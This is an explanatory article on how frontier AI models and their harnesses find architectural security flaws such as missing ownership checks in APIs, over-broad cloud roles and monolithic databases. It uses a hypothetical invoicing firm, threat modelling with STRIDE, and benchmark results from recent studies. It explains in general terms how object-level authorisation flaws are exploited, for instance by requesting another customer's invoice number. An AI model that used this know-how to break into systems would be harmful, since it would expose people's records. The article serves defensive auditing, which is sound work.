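# How frontier AI models find architectural security flaws: poorly secured APIs, excessive permissions and monolithic designs

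## What are architectural flaws, and why do ordinary scanners miss them?

An architectural flaw is a security weakness in a computer system's design rather than a mistake in a line of its code. Every line can work as its author intended and the system can still give a stranger somebody else's records, because no one designed a check to prevent it. Common examples are an application programming interface (API) that returns data without checking whose data it is, an account that has more permissions than its work requires, and a program built as a single block, where a break-in at one point exposes everything else.

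Finding architectural flaws has traditionally required a person to read the code and configuration, work out what the system should allow, and compare that with what it does allow. Automatic scanners catch many coding mistakes but miss most architectural flaws. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can now do much of this reading, which helps both the people who maintain a system and anyone who wants to break into it.

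The damage from an architectural flaw can be hard to undo. In November 2025, a flaw in the API of OpenReview, a website that handles peer review for many machine-learning conferences, revealed who had written and reviewed over 10,000 papers submitted to one conference (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, *ABSENTIA*, 2026). People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored the scores from before the breach and gave every paper a new area chair (the person who oversees its reviews), but they could not make anyone anonymous again. Such flaws can also lead to fines, such as the €251 million that the Irish Data Protection Commission imposed on Meta in December 2024 over an access-control design defect that had exposed the profiles of 29 million users (Liu, He and colleagues, *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, 2026).

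### An invoicing firm

Suppose a small firm sends out invoices for other businesses. These customers use a website and a phone app, which both reach the firm's servers through an API, the set of requests that one program accepts from others. Each kind of request has an address and a method, such as read or delete, which together make a route, or endpoint. One route searches a customer's invoices, another returns a single invoice by its number, and another changes the bank details printed on the invoices.

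Every night, an export job copies the day's invoices into files in cloud storage, where the customers' accountants pick them up. The job runs under a cloud role, a named set of permissions that the cloud provider attaches to a program. The engineer who set it up chose a broad role so that the job would work the first time. A single database holds invoices, payments, login details and staff accounts, and every function of the firm's software connects to it with the same credentials.

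The customers, the staff and the export job are all principals. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, the source of much of this vocabulary, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. A permission is one form of allowed access, so permission to read an invoice is different from permission to change it.

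Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that principal may perform this action on this resource. People often confuse the two, which causes many flaws. *Avoiding the Top 10 Security Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with a cash machine, where a card and a PIN establish who the customer is but do not entitle her to withdraw any amount she likes.

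A trust boundary separates the phone app from the server, and the server must check any data or requests that cross it before relying on them. The customer controls the phone, so the firm cannot be sure what software on it produced a given request. Arce and colleagues make the same point about business partners, whose API calls also come from machines the firm does not control.

The firm has three weaknesses. First, the route that returns a single invoice never checks who owns it. This is broken access control, an authorisation failure in which the system allows actions its policy forbids. Second, the export job's role has excess permissions, meaning permissions the job does not need. Third, the design is monolithic because its parts share one database and one set of credentials. In a modular design, the parts would have separate permissions and communicate only through narrow, checked interfaces.

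### Bugs and flaws

Arce and colleagues, writing for the IEEE Center for Secure Design, use "bug" for a problem in the implementation and "flaw" for a problem that comes from a mistake or oversight in the design, though it may also show up in the code. They thought the industry had spent its effort on bugs and neglected flaws, which is why the center brought practitioners together in 2014.

As an example of a bug, suppose the firm's search route once built its database query by pasting the customer's search text straight into the command. Most searches worked, but text with the right punctuation would have become part of the command, allowing the customer to change what the database did. This is called SQL injection. The programmer meant to search for some words but wrote a line that did more, and the fix is to rewrite that line so it sends the text to the database separately, as a value.

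As an example of a flaw, suppose a payroll app hides the "approve" button from junior staff, but the server accepts an approval from anyone who has logged in. The app hides the button correctly and the server records approvals correctly, so no single line of code is wrong. The designer assumed that the user interface would limit what users could send, which is one of the mistaken beliefs about client software that Arce and colleagues list. Fixing the flaw means moving the decision to the server, which requires deciding where to store users' permissions and which routes must check them. OWASP, a community that publishes widely used rankings of web security risks, says in *Insecure Design* that a perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design, because the necessary controls never existed. SANS's *different ways of looking at security bugs* reports the view of Gary McGraw, one of the 2014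 group, that bugs are numerous, small and fairly easy to find by scanning, while design flaws cost more to change and take training to understand.

*Bugs and flaws* (Wall, 2006) quotes a mailing-list debate in which Crispin Cowan objected that "bug" and "flaw" are exact synonyms and that the real contrast is between errors of implementation and errors of design. He was probably right about ordinary English, but the choice of words matters little. The more serious problem is that the line between implementation errors and design errors is unclear for the missing ownership check.

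If forty of the invoicing firm's routes check ownership and one does not, somebody forgot the check, and adding a condition to one query fixes it. But if the firm has no common place for such checks, the author of each new route has to remember to write one, and sooner or later somebody will forget. Fixing the route that leaks today won't protect the one a new employee writes next month. The same line is missing in both cases, so a person who looks only at that code can't tell whether the flaw is a single oversight or a problem with the design.

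Architecture consists of the decisions behind the code. *Towards Leveraging LLMs to Generate Abstract Penetration Test Cases from Software Architecture* (Jafari, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) treats an architecture as a sequence of design decisions. The structural ones include where a system stores entitlements and when and where it enforces access checks. The paper draws on the Common Architectural Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of 224 security weaknesses rooted in architecture. Arce and colleagues had already recommended that shared infrastructure carry out authorisation checks, as it usually does for logins.

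### Principles from 1975

None of this is new. Saltzer and Schroeder, writing about computers that many people shared through terminals, observed that a secure system must prevent all unauthorised use. This is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that its designers had anticipated every possible threat. Since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Most of these principles apply directly to the invoicing firm.

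*Least privilege* is the principle that every program and user should have only the privileges their work requires. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens investigations, because if somebody misuses a privilege, only the few programs that held it need auditing. The export job's role violates this principle.

*Complete mediation* is the one that the invoice route breaks. "Every access to every object must be checked for authority," Saltzer and Schroeder wrote, and they meant it to cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running. They were also suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since a person's authority may have changed in the meantime. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, have turned the principle into a definition that a program can test, restricted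 to the stored objects that a request selects. Before an access takes effect, a check earlier on the same path through the code must have done four things:

- acted for the authenticated caller, and not for some other identity named in the request;
- concerned the very object that the code goes on to touch;
- ended the request if it failed;
- been strong enough for the operation, so that permission to read does not license a deletion.

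Each condition fails in practice. A route can contain a check that looks thorough and concerns the wrong object.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system denies access unless stated conditions are met. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to keep out someone who should get in, and that person complains, whereas an error in a mechanism that excludes people lets someone in, and possibly nobody ever notices. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares the principle to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

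*Separation of privilege* requires two keys instead of one, held by different people or programs, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to compromise what the keys protect.

*Economy of mechanism* means keeping the design small and simple, for a reason specific to security. Normal users don't try unwanted ways into a system, so an error that opens one doesn't disturb normal use, and testing by use won't reveal it. Somebody has to inspect the mechanism line by line, which is only feasible if there are few lines.

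Under a related principle, *least common mechanism*, designers should minimize the mechanisms that all users share and depend on, since each one is a possible path for information between users. The firm's single database is one such mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder saw a violation as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design carefully, but they did not consider the principles absolute rules. A small firm with one database may have reviewed the design and accepted the risk.

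### How common the flaws are

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) ranks broken access control first, as the previous edition did in 2021, and insecure design sixth. Insecure design entered the list in 2021 at fourth place. OWASP attributes its drop to the rise of misconfiguration and software supply chain failures, and also notes that the industry has become better at considering threats at the design stage. The two categories overlap, because OWASP counts violations of least privilege as broken access control, and these are often matters of design.

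OWASP keeps a separate list for APIs, which it last published in 2023, according to Cloudflare's *What is the OWASP API Security Top 10?*. The list begins with broken object-level authorisation, the failure to check whether a caller may access a particular object. The firm's invoice route is a clear example. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) moved missing authorisation up from ninth place to fourth in a year. Yang and colleagues note that valid reports of object-level authorisation failures keep rising on bug-bounty platforms, where companies pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, while reports of injection fall.

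On average, only 3.73 per cent of the applications tested had one or more of the 40 weakness types in the category OWASP ranks first. The data cover more than 2.8 million applications, but OWASP concedes that the results are largely limited to what the industry can test for automatically. For that reason, it fills two of the ten places from a survey of practitioners. If automatic tests are bad at detecting missing authorisation, the true share is probably a good deal higher.

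### Following a value through the code

The standard tool for automatically testing source code is the static analyser, which searches the code for known patterns of weakness without running it. It is good at finding injection flaws, but the method it uses to find them works badly for authorisation flaws.

Somebody first lists the sources and sinks for a programming language and its libraries. Sources are functions that read input from a request, and sinks are operations that must not receive such input unchecked, such as the function that runs a database command. The analyser marks every value from a source as tainted and follows the mark as the program copies the value into a variable, joins it to other text or passes it to another function. It reports any path by which a marked value can reach a sink without first going through something that makes it safe.

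In the firm's old search route, the search text goes from the request into a variable, then into a database command, which the database runs. The repair fixes the defect by sending the text to the database in a form that cannot alter the command. The analyser needs no information about invoices to find this defect, because user input must not turn into commands in any application. The same set of rules therefore works for every application written in the language.

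The route that returns a single invoice takes an invoice number from the address and asks the database for the invoice with that number. It handles the number safely, so the user's input cannot change the command. The only flaw is that the query doesn't also require the invoice to belong to the caller's account, so any logged-in customer can read any other customer's invoices. Duarte and colleagues put two routes much like these side by side, in the same file and behind the same login check.

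A scanner has no path to follow here. Duarte and colleagues describe authorisation as a relation, permitted(u, r), which holds when principal u may act on resource r. For the invoicing firm, it holds when u's account owns invoice r. Another company might let everyone in the office open every invoice, in which case permitted(u, r) holds for every u who can log in, and the same code is correct. Nobody can write a rule that distinguishes the two companies without first seeing the application.

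Liu and colleagues give the same idea a form that shows what the analyser lacks. Let Q be the set of all requests that an application could receive. The intended policy P assigns to each request in Q the answer "allow" or "deny", and so does the code, whose answers they call P_impl. The application's access-control vulnerabilities are then the requests on which the code is too generous:

Vuln = { q in Q : P(q) = deny and P_impl(q) = allow }

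An analyser with access to the code has P_impl, at least in principle, but it does not have P. Liu and colleagues observe that applications rarely document their intended policy and that the source code is often its only real specification. The analyser would then have to check the code against itself. Programs do contain hints about the intended policy, such as the owning-account column in the invoice table and its use in neighbouring routes. But picking up such hints requires interpreting the program, which a rule about sources and sinks does not do.

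A cruder rule that flags every query fetching a record by a number taken from the request would catch the invoice route, but it would also flag every harmless route of the same shape, because the check may be elsewhere in the code. Yang and colleagues list the places where a check can sit: a comparison with the owner's identity, a query limited to the caller's own organisation, a permission function deep inside another component, an annotation above the handler, a guard attached to the router in another file, or a check on a parent object whose permissions the record inherits. Showing that a check is missing means ruling out all of these places across the whole application, which is a small-scale case of Saltzer and Schroeder's negative requirement.

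CodeQL and Semgrep, two widely used analysers, have some authorisation rules, but those rules look for the conventional guard of a particular web framework. In the test by Duarte and colleagues, neither tool found any of 30 publicly disclosed flaws. A guard may be present but protect the wrong thing, and if it is absent, the rules have nothing to match. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes the missing condition as "not syntactically present" in the vulnerable code.

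Tools that examine a running system also have limits. A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach the server. If a customer with a valid login sends a well-formed request for someone else's invoice, the firewall can't detect the problem because, as *BACGUARD* (2026) explains, the record of ownership is in the database. Dynamic testers can directly test permitted(u, r) for the pairs they try, by replaying one user's requests under another user's login and comparing the responses. But they need a running copy of the system and an account for each role, and they cover only the routes they reach.

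Pattern-matching misses the firm's other two weaknesses for a similar reason. The export job has excessive permissions if it is allowed to do more than it needs to, but usually no file states what it needs. A policy file does state what the job may do, although working out what a role can effectively do takes more than reading one file. The shared database is a valid configuration, and whether it is a mistake depends on what the firm keeps in it and who can reach it.

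### Models as readers

Finding these flaws therefore requires a judgement about what the system is for, which a language model can try to make. It can read a route's code together with the data model behind it and infer, much as an engineer would, that invoices have owners and that only the owners should see them. But this inferred policy is a guess at P, and if it is wrong, somebody can waste an afternoon investigating a confident report based on it.

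Researchers usually run the model as an agent, which pursues a task over many steps by calling tools such as a file reader or a command line, rather than just pasting in code and asking for flaws. They build a harness around the agent, which is software that supplies the tools, divides the work into steps and checks the output. Duarte and colleagues argue that the harness matters a great deal for finding authorisation flaws. The applications they studied had a median of 220 routes, and an agent told only to look for flaws reads the code unsystematically and leaves no record of what it skipped.

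Two numbers describe how well any such tool performs. Recall is the share of the real flaws that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. If the firm's software had ten flaws, and a tool produced twenty reports, eight of which described different real flaws, its recall would be 80 per cent and its precision 40 per cent. A tool can raise its recall by reporting everything, or its precision by reporting only what is obvious, so neither number means much alone. Recall is also hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real application. Duarte and colleagues therefore count how many already disclosed flaws a tool rediscovers. To measure precision, they have a separate checker go back to the code and decide whether each reported flaw is there.

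## How does a model build a picture of a system from its code, configuration and design documents?

The check missing from the invoice route could be in any of half a dozen other places, and only someone who knows what the export job does can tell that its permissions are excessive. To assess either flaw, a model therefore needs a picture of the whole system that shows its parts, who uses them and where data passes between them. Security engineers build such pictures by hand in an exercise called threat modelling. They work out how an attacker could misuse each part of a system and what would prevent it, ideally before anyone writes the code. Most attempts to give this work to a model follow the same procedure.

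### What the files contain

A model examining the invoicing firm might have six kinds of material, each with its own gaps.

| Input | What it reveals about the firm | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Every route, the query behind it and any ownership check | Why a check is absent |
| Infrastructure-as-code files, from which a tool creates servers, databases and storage | The single database, the storage for exported invoices, the export job's role | Changes that somebody later made by hand |
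| API specification, a list of routes with their inputs and responses | The routes the firm means to offer and the login each requires | Undocumented routes and, usually, who owns which records |
| Permission policies | What the export job may do, and to which resources | What the job needs to do |
| Architecture diagrams and design notes | The purpose of each part and what the designers trusted | Whatever has changed since someone drew them |
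| Answers from the running system | What a given login can fetch today | Anything the tester did not try |

A mismatch between two inputs often points to a flaw more clearly than anything in either input alone. Suppose the specification allows only account administrators to use the route that changes bank details, but the code checks only that the caller has logged in. The code alone doesn't reveal the flaw, because a firm might let all its users change those details. The specification gives the model the intended policy, which a static analyser lacks, so the model can recognise that a check is missing.

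### Drawing the system and asking what could go wrong

The model first lists what is in the firm's system and who or what can act on it. The components are the website, the phone app, the API server and the export job. The data stores are the database and the cloud storage. The principals, or holders of permissions, are the customers, their accountants, the staff and the export job. The export job is listed twice because it is a program that also holds permissions.

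The model next builds a data-flow diagram, which has four kinds of element: external entities such as the accountants, processes such as the API server, data stores, and the flows between them. The phone sends invoice numbers to the server, which queries the database. Each night, the export job transfers invoices from the database to storage, where the accountants fetch them.

The analyst then marks the trust boundaries. One runs between the phone and the server, and another between the storage and the accountants. A third should separate the export job from payments and staff accounts, which it doesn't need to access, but the system doesn't enforce that boundary because the credentials are shared.

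The last step is to ask, at each element and boundary, what could go wrong. STRIDE, a scheme from Microsoft, supplies six standard answers. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026), which applies it to greenhouses, calls it the most widely adopted method. For the invoicing firm, the answers might be:

- **Spoofing**, or posing as another principal: somebody logs in with a customer's stolen password.
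- **Tampering**, or changing data without authority: one customer replaces the bank details on another's invoices, and the payments go to the wrong account.
- **Repudiation**, or denying an action that nobody can prove: the database's own log cannot show which function changed the details, because they all connect under one name.
- **Information disclosure**: the invoice route returns other customers' invoices.
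- **Denial of service**: one enormous search ties up the database that everything else depends on.
- **Elevation of privilege**: an intruder who takes over the export job can do everything its broad role allows.

STRIDE assigns its threat categories according to the type of element. Repudiation, for example, applies to an accountant, who can deny having downloaded a file, but not to the stored file. *Architecture-Derived CBOMs for Cryptographic Migration* (2026) also applies the categories directly to trust boundaries.

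Conventional software can derive threats from a diagram. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool does this using a fixed library, so two systems with diagrams of the same shape get much the same threats. A language model can also read the labels and the accompanying text, and may work out that changing bank details deserves more attention than changing a font.

### Tests on designs alone

In March 2026, Jafari and colleagues tested whether models could find authorisation problems in a design without seeing code. They gave GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro text versions of three component designs, for a bank, a power grid and a factory that lets an outside contractor repair its machines. For each design, the models had to write one "abstract penetration test case" per weakness, covering five authorisation weaknesses. These test cases include an entry point, a target, a threat and the kind of weakness, but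 no tool or exploit.

In the factory design, the contractor's technician may read a machine's logs only after the machine has failed. In one test case, the model suggested that the system might check the technician's role but not the machine's state. This is a guess, because the model has not seen the code, but the architect can use it to specify that the server must check both conditions, and a tester can use it to try requesting the logs while the machine is running normally.

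Practitioners involved in the study rated between 40 and 87 per cent of the test cases correct, and between 67 and 93 per cent useful, depending on the model and the number of examples in the prompt. Gemini-3-Pro had the highest correctness score when given one example and the lowest when given several. Each percentage rests on only 15 test cases, so a single case moves it by almost seven points and the ranking of prompts means little. The models sometimes invented components or connected the wrong ones, despite an instruction in the prompt to use only names from the design.

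*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, May 2026) compared two tools on a cloud system and a banking application, both deliberately built with flaws. The tools were Microsoft's and the researchers' own ThreMoLIA, which uses GPT-5, and both received only diagrams and descriptions of the applications. In its best configuration, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 known flaws, while Microsoft's tool covered 39. The flaws that only ThreMoLIA covered included an insecure direct object reference, the same kind of flaw as the one in the invoice route.

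ThreMoLIA found more flaws when it had more documentation. It covered 46 of 63 flaws from the bank's data-flow diagram alone, and 54 with some project documentation. Merging the results of two runs that used documentation brought the total to 58.

These figures are easy to overinterpret. An expert counted a flaw as covered if any generated threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable, and Adamov and colleagues did not penalise threats that matched no flaw, so a tool could improve its score by listing more threats. "A user might fetch another user's record" is also a reasonable concern for almost any application that stores users' records. A diagram rarely shows whether the application prevents this, so a reviewer still has to check the code for the 65 covered flaws.

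Models have done less well in comparisons with human threat modellers. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two biometric login systems. The tools did poorly overall, especially on the threats experts had found. Prompt style mattered about as much as the underlying model. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports a similar gap for o1, o3 and Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats, although the models also produced plausible threats not on the list. These models are now old, so some of the gap may have closed.

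### Cloud infrastructure code

Infrastructure code specifies a system more exactly than a diagram does, because a tool builds the real system from it. For *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 designs for Amazon Web Services (AWS), each with its infrastructure code and a threat model written by security engineers. They asked six AI models to write their own threat models and measured how much of the engineers' version each one covered.

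GPT-4.1 did best overall. With three worked examples and an extra description of how the components connect, it recalled 98.7 per cent of the STRIDE categories in the engineers' threat models. A model could score close to 100 per cent without understanding anything by naming all six categories every time, so the more specific measures give a better idea of GPT-4.1's ability. It recalled 56 per cent of the affected AWS services and 39 per cent of the weakness types.

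The extra description was a short program that draws the architecture diagram. In prompts without worked examples, adding it raised GPT-4.1's recall of affected services from 45 to 51 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 46 to 53. Much of that information was already in the infrastructure code, so the gain suggests that stating the connections helps a model even when it could have worked them out. The diagram program did not help every model in every setting. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weakest of the six, recalled 58 per cent of the STRIDE categories with the diagram program alone, but 20 per cent when the prompt also contained three examples. All six models date from before June 2025.

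### Are models worse at judging systems than at recalling facts?

*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, December 2025) graded five models using Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research whose six levels are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. At the lowest level, the models answered multiple-choice questions. At the fifth, evaluating, they wrote full threat models for 26 small web projects, and at the sixth, creating, they did assignments from a graduate course.

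Two of the models came from OpenAI (GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-5-Mini) and one from Google (Gemini-2.5-Flash). The other two were small open models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with seven billion. On threat modelling, Llama scored under 50 out of 100, Qwen about 68, GPT-4o-Mini 81 and GPT-5-Mini 93. Gemini scored 69 or 87, depending on a setting that controls how random its output is.

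The general conclusion therefore fits the weaker models much better than it fits GPT-5-Mini, which stayed above the study's strictest reliability threshold at all six levels. Siddiq and colleagues attribute GPT-5-Mini's result to stronger reasoning. Later and larger models would probably do at least as well on this test.

But a high score on this test is limited evidence of skill. A report gets full marks for threats if it lists at least five distinct ones, each with a STRIDE category, an entry point and a mitigation, so the rubric measures completeness more directly than correctness. GPT-5-Mini also scored only 6.5 out of 10 on the course's threat modelling assignment. Some of the 51 recurring misconceptions in the study would mislead a reviewer of the invoicing firm. For example, models confused authentication with authorisation, and proposed to fix an insecure direct object reference by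 changing the request type instead of checking who owns the record.

### Recovering the design from a large codebase

Siddiq and colleagues chose small projects partly because large ones may not fit in a model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. A model may also miss material in the middle of a long context. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers, lists the usual ways to deal with these problems: retrieving only the relevant pieces of a larger collection, summarising long output from tools, and matching text by meaning.

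In November 2026, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues used 93 open-source Java and Python projects to test how well an agent can recover a design this way (*A Hybrid Approach for Automated Security Pattern Recovery*). They looked for five standard security designs, such as password login and session-based access control. Each design has roles, such as enforcing a decision or storing passwords. An agent searched the code for whatever played each role, or reported that nothing did. A conventional program then traced the calls between those pieces of code to establish the order in which they act.

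The four models tested were GPT-6.1 Sol, Muse Spark, DeepSeek-v4.0-Flash and GLM-5.3. On average, they correctly classified 84 per cent of roles as present in the code, supplied by an outside library or missing. The order of the calls was harder to recover, with an average score of 0.66 out of 1. Most of that error came from the models choosing the wrong code for a role. When the agent matched every role to exactly the right piece of code, the conventional program recovered the whole sequence in 73 of 80 cases.

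Searching also scaled much better to large codebases than reading everything. In 16 of the 100 test cases, the code exceeded the limit of a million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), so a model could not read it whole. A codebase ten times larger cost seven to ten times more to read whole, but at most 1.9 times more to search. A search cost about half a cent with GLM-5.3 and four or five cents with GPT-6.1 Sol.

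The models' mistakes about missing roles matter most for security. GPT-6.1 Sol reported 48 per cent of the roles supplied by outside libraries as missing, which would cause false alarms in a search for flaws. But it wrongly reported only 18 per cent of the roles that really were missing as present, compared with 30 to 34 per cent for the other three models. This second kind of error hides a flaw, because the reviewer believes that a check exists.

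Frameworks make this harder by connecting code at run time. In Spring, a Java framework, a programmer can put an annotation above a function, and the framework checks the caller's permissions before running it. No call in the source code leads to the check, so the tracing program missed it. Three of the four models scored better here when they read the whole codebase at once, but Nguyen and colleagues credit this to general knowledge of how Spring behaves rather than to anything the models read. That knowledge may be wrong for a Spring application with custom machinery. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes agents that turn a repository into trees of possible attacks, says its scanner could miss custom middleware and legacy components in production systems.

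Having a model map a system first may help it find flaws. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested three models on flaws that Airbnb had confirmed and fixed in its own software. In one test, the agent saw only the code change that introduced a flaw and the surrounding repository. In the other, it audited the repository as it was just before the fix. Its instructions for the audit were to map the entry points and trust boundaries, follow the data from users to dangerous operations, and then verify that every entry point had a working access check.

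| Model | Flaws found from the code change (of 40) | Flaws found in the audit (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 61% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32% | 71% |
| Opus 4.7 | 18% | 37% |

The comparison does not isolate the effect of mapping, because the two sets of flaws differed, the audit prompt was less strict about false alarms and included worked examples, and the agent started the audit with a list of files. Still, the records of the agents' actions support the idea that they had been looking at too little. All three models used their tools about twice as often in the audit. When given only a code change, Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported nothing in 12 of the 40 cases. Most of these were small changes, such as a new parameter or feature flag, and Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri say authorisation flaws most often slip in through changes like these.

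Even after opening more files, Sonnet 4.6 sometimes identified a suspicious function, found an authorisation annotation on a similar function nearby, and stopped without confirming that the annotation covered the suspicious one. Duarte and colleagues' harness works from a graph of the application's routes, which makes such omissions easier to spot.

### What the files cannot settle

A model may read every file correctly and still not find the intended policy. If the invoicing firm never wrote down whether an accountant with two clients may see both clients' invoices in one list, the model has to guess. Jafari and colleagues' prompt told the model to mark a weakness as uncertain and state what information was missing. This is sensible, because asking the firm's engineers a question is more useful than reporting a confident finding based on a guess.

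Hand-maintained documentation also tends to diverge from the code, as *Generating Software Architecture Description from Source Code using Reverse Engineering* (2025) notes. Infrastructure code can diverge from the live system in the same way. If the nightly export fails, an engineer might widen the job's permissions in the cloud provider's control panel to get it running again. The file in the repository would still list the narrower permissions, so a model that reads only the repository would find nothing wrong. Detecting the change requires querying the live system. The test by Munshi and colleagues uses static snapshots of designs, so its scores don't measure how well models handle this kind of divergence.

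Some settings that look like mistakes are deliberate. The firm may have made one storage folder public because it holds only logos and blank forms, or let support staff open any invoice because customers call with questions about them. A model may read the configuration correctly and still report these choices as flaws. Engineers can prevent some of these reports by recording each decision next to the code, with the reason and the conditions under which it holds. The model should still check those conditions, since someone may have put a customer's invoices in the public folder after the firm approved it for logos.

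## How do models find APIs that fail to check who may do what?

Liu and colleagues, following OWASP's list of API risks, describe three levels at which an API can fail to check authorisation. At the function level, callers can use a route that should be closed to people in their role. The invoicing firm would have this flaw if any logged-in customer could use the route meant for account administrators to change bank details. At the object level, callers are allowed to use the route, but it also gives them access to objects they shouldn't reach. The firm's invoice route has this flaw because it lets customers open each other's invoices. At the property level, callers are allowed to access the object, but they can also reach fields that should be closed to them. For example, if each invoice record contained a private staff note about late payments and the route returned the whole record, customers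 could read the notes on their own invoices.

Property-level failures can involve writing data as well as reading it. Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API security risks* (2023) explains that OWASP created this category in 2023 by combining two older ones, excessive data exposure and mass assignment. Mass assignment typically happens when a server copies every field in a request into the stored record. A customer who is allowed to correct the address on an invoice might then also be able to mark it as paid.

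A model needs different knowledge to judge each level. It has to know which roles exist, who owns each object, and which fields are private. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), from the company that makes the analyser of the same name, illustrates the last of these with two almost identical routes. Both look up a user by number. One returns the whole record, including a home address and passport number, while the other returns only a username and email address. If usernames and email addresses are meant to be public in that application, only the route that returns the whole record is a flaw. (IDOR stands for insecure direct object reference, an older name for a common form of object-level failure.)

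### What real cases look like

Bug-bounty reports give some idea of how object-level failures happen in practice. Kaur (2026), in *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild*, examined 200 reports that companies disclosed on HackerOne between January 2021 and January 2026, all tagged as access-control problems. Only 84 described a confirmed object-level failure. Many of the others described a different kind of bug, so a company that estimates its exposure by counting tags will overestimate it.

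Kaur sorted the 84 cases into six families according to why the authorisation failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled in a fixed form for each report, and a person reviewed the doubtful ones.

| Family | Cases (of 84) | What it might look like at the invoicing firm |
|---|---|---|
| Action on another user's object | 35 (42%) | A customer cancels someone else's invoice |
| Direct reference to another user's object | 31 (37%) | A customer reads someone else's invoice by changing its number |
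| Tenant isolation | 7 (8%) | A request names another business's account, and the server lists everything in it |
| Workflow context | 5 (6%) | An accountant whom a customer has dismissed can still open its invoices |
| Chained disclosure | 4 (5%) | One route reveals the identifier of an attached file, and another returns the file to anyone who supplies the identifier |
| Object rebinding | 2 (2%) | A request changes the field that says who owns an invoice, and the server accepts it |

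The boundaries between the rows are not always clear. Kaur counts a leak between organisations as a failure of tenant isolation, so the firm's invoice route could belong in the second or third row, depending on whether its accounts represent people or businesses.

The sample is also too small to say which of the two largest families is more common. Their confidence intervals overlap heavily (32 to 52 per cent and 27 to 48 per cent), and direct references are more common if every company counts equally. HackerOne and the US Department of Defense together account for a quarter of the cases, while only one case comes from finance. Kaur took the reports with the most upvotes, which probably favours dramatic cases. The study excludes function-level failures, so it can't show how common they are compared with object-level ones.

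A more reliable finding is that many of these flaws let people do more than read data. About 52 per cent of the cases involved reading data and 46 per cent involved modifying it, deleting it or triggering an action, so a tester who only tries to read other people's data would miss nearly half of them. In one case, a Mozilla route deleted whichever account matched the email address in the request, without checking that the address belonged to the caller.

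In 86 per cent of cases, the caller reached an object belonging to somebody with the same privileges, which is called a horizontal failure. In another 12 per cent, the object belonged to somebody with more privileges, which is called a vertical failure. For example, an ordinary user of Nextcloud, a file-sharing system, could delete storage that an administrator had set up. A check on roles alone would not have stopped this, because the user was allowed to call the route.

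Hard-to-guess identifiers reduce the risk but don't remove it. Of the 51 reports that specified the type of identifier, 61 per cent involved sequential numbers. Others involved usernames, email addresses, random identifiers that had leaked elsewhere, and codes that looked random but contained an easily decoded sequential number.

### The invoice route, step by step

Suppose a customer opens her own invoice, number 1041, in the firm's app. The app sends the server a request for invoice 1041, with a token that shows she has logged in. The server checks the token, looks up invoice 1041 in the database and returns it.

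If she requests invoice 1042, which belongs to another business, the server goes through the same steps. The login check passes because she is logged in. The database finds the invoice because it exists. The server never compares the invoice's account with hers, so it sends her the invoice.

Barach (2026) observes in *AuthProbe* that a malicious request of this kind is byte-for-byte identical to a legitimate one. Barach's dynamic scanner works out which objects each of its users owns, then requests one user's objects under another's login. A test that only compares what users can read won't detect missing checks on deletion.

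Adding an account condition to the database query fixes a route that has no ownership check. Many other routes check the wrong thing, which makes the flaw harder for people and models to see.

Semgrep's 2025 article describes an invoice route whose address contains an organisation number and an invoice number. An engineer adds a check that the invoice belongs to the organisation. The caller chooses both numbers, so anyone who supplies a matching pair still gets the invoice, even though the code appears to check ownership. The server must also check that the caller belongs to the organisation.

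Semgrep (2026) found real applications that make the reverse mistake. They check whether the caller may use a parent object, then change a child object that the request identifies separately. At the invoicing firm, a route might confirm that a customer owns invoice 1041 and then delete a payment record by its number, without confirming that the payment belongs to that invoice. Looking up the payment by its own number and the invoice number together would fix this.

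### How ABSENTIA audits an application

A real application may have several hundred routes, and a model has to reach a vulnerable one before it can judge it. ABSENTIA, the harness Duarte and colleagues built for this purpose, works in stages.

It begins by profiling the application. An agent lists the directories, reads the files that declare outside libraries and checks which of those libraries the code uses. For Indico, an open-source conference management system, it identified the Flask web framework, two kinds of database and the library that handles logins. The agent also works out whether the application uses ownership, ranked roles or both to decide who may see which records.

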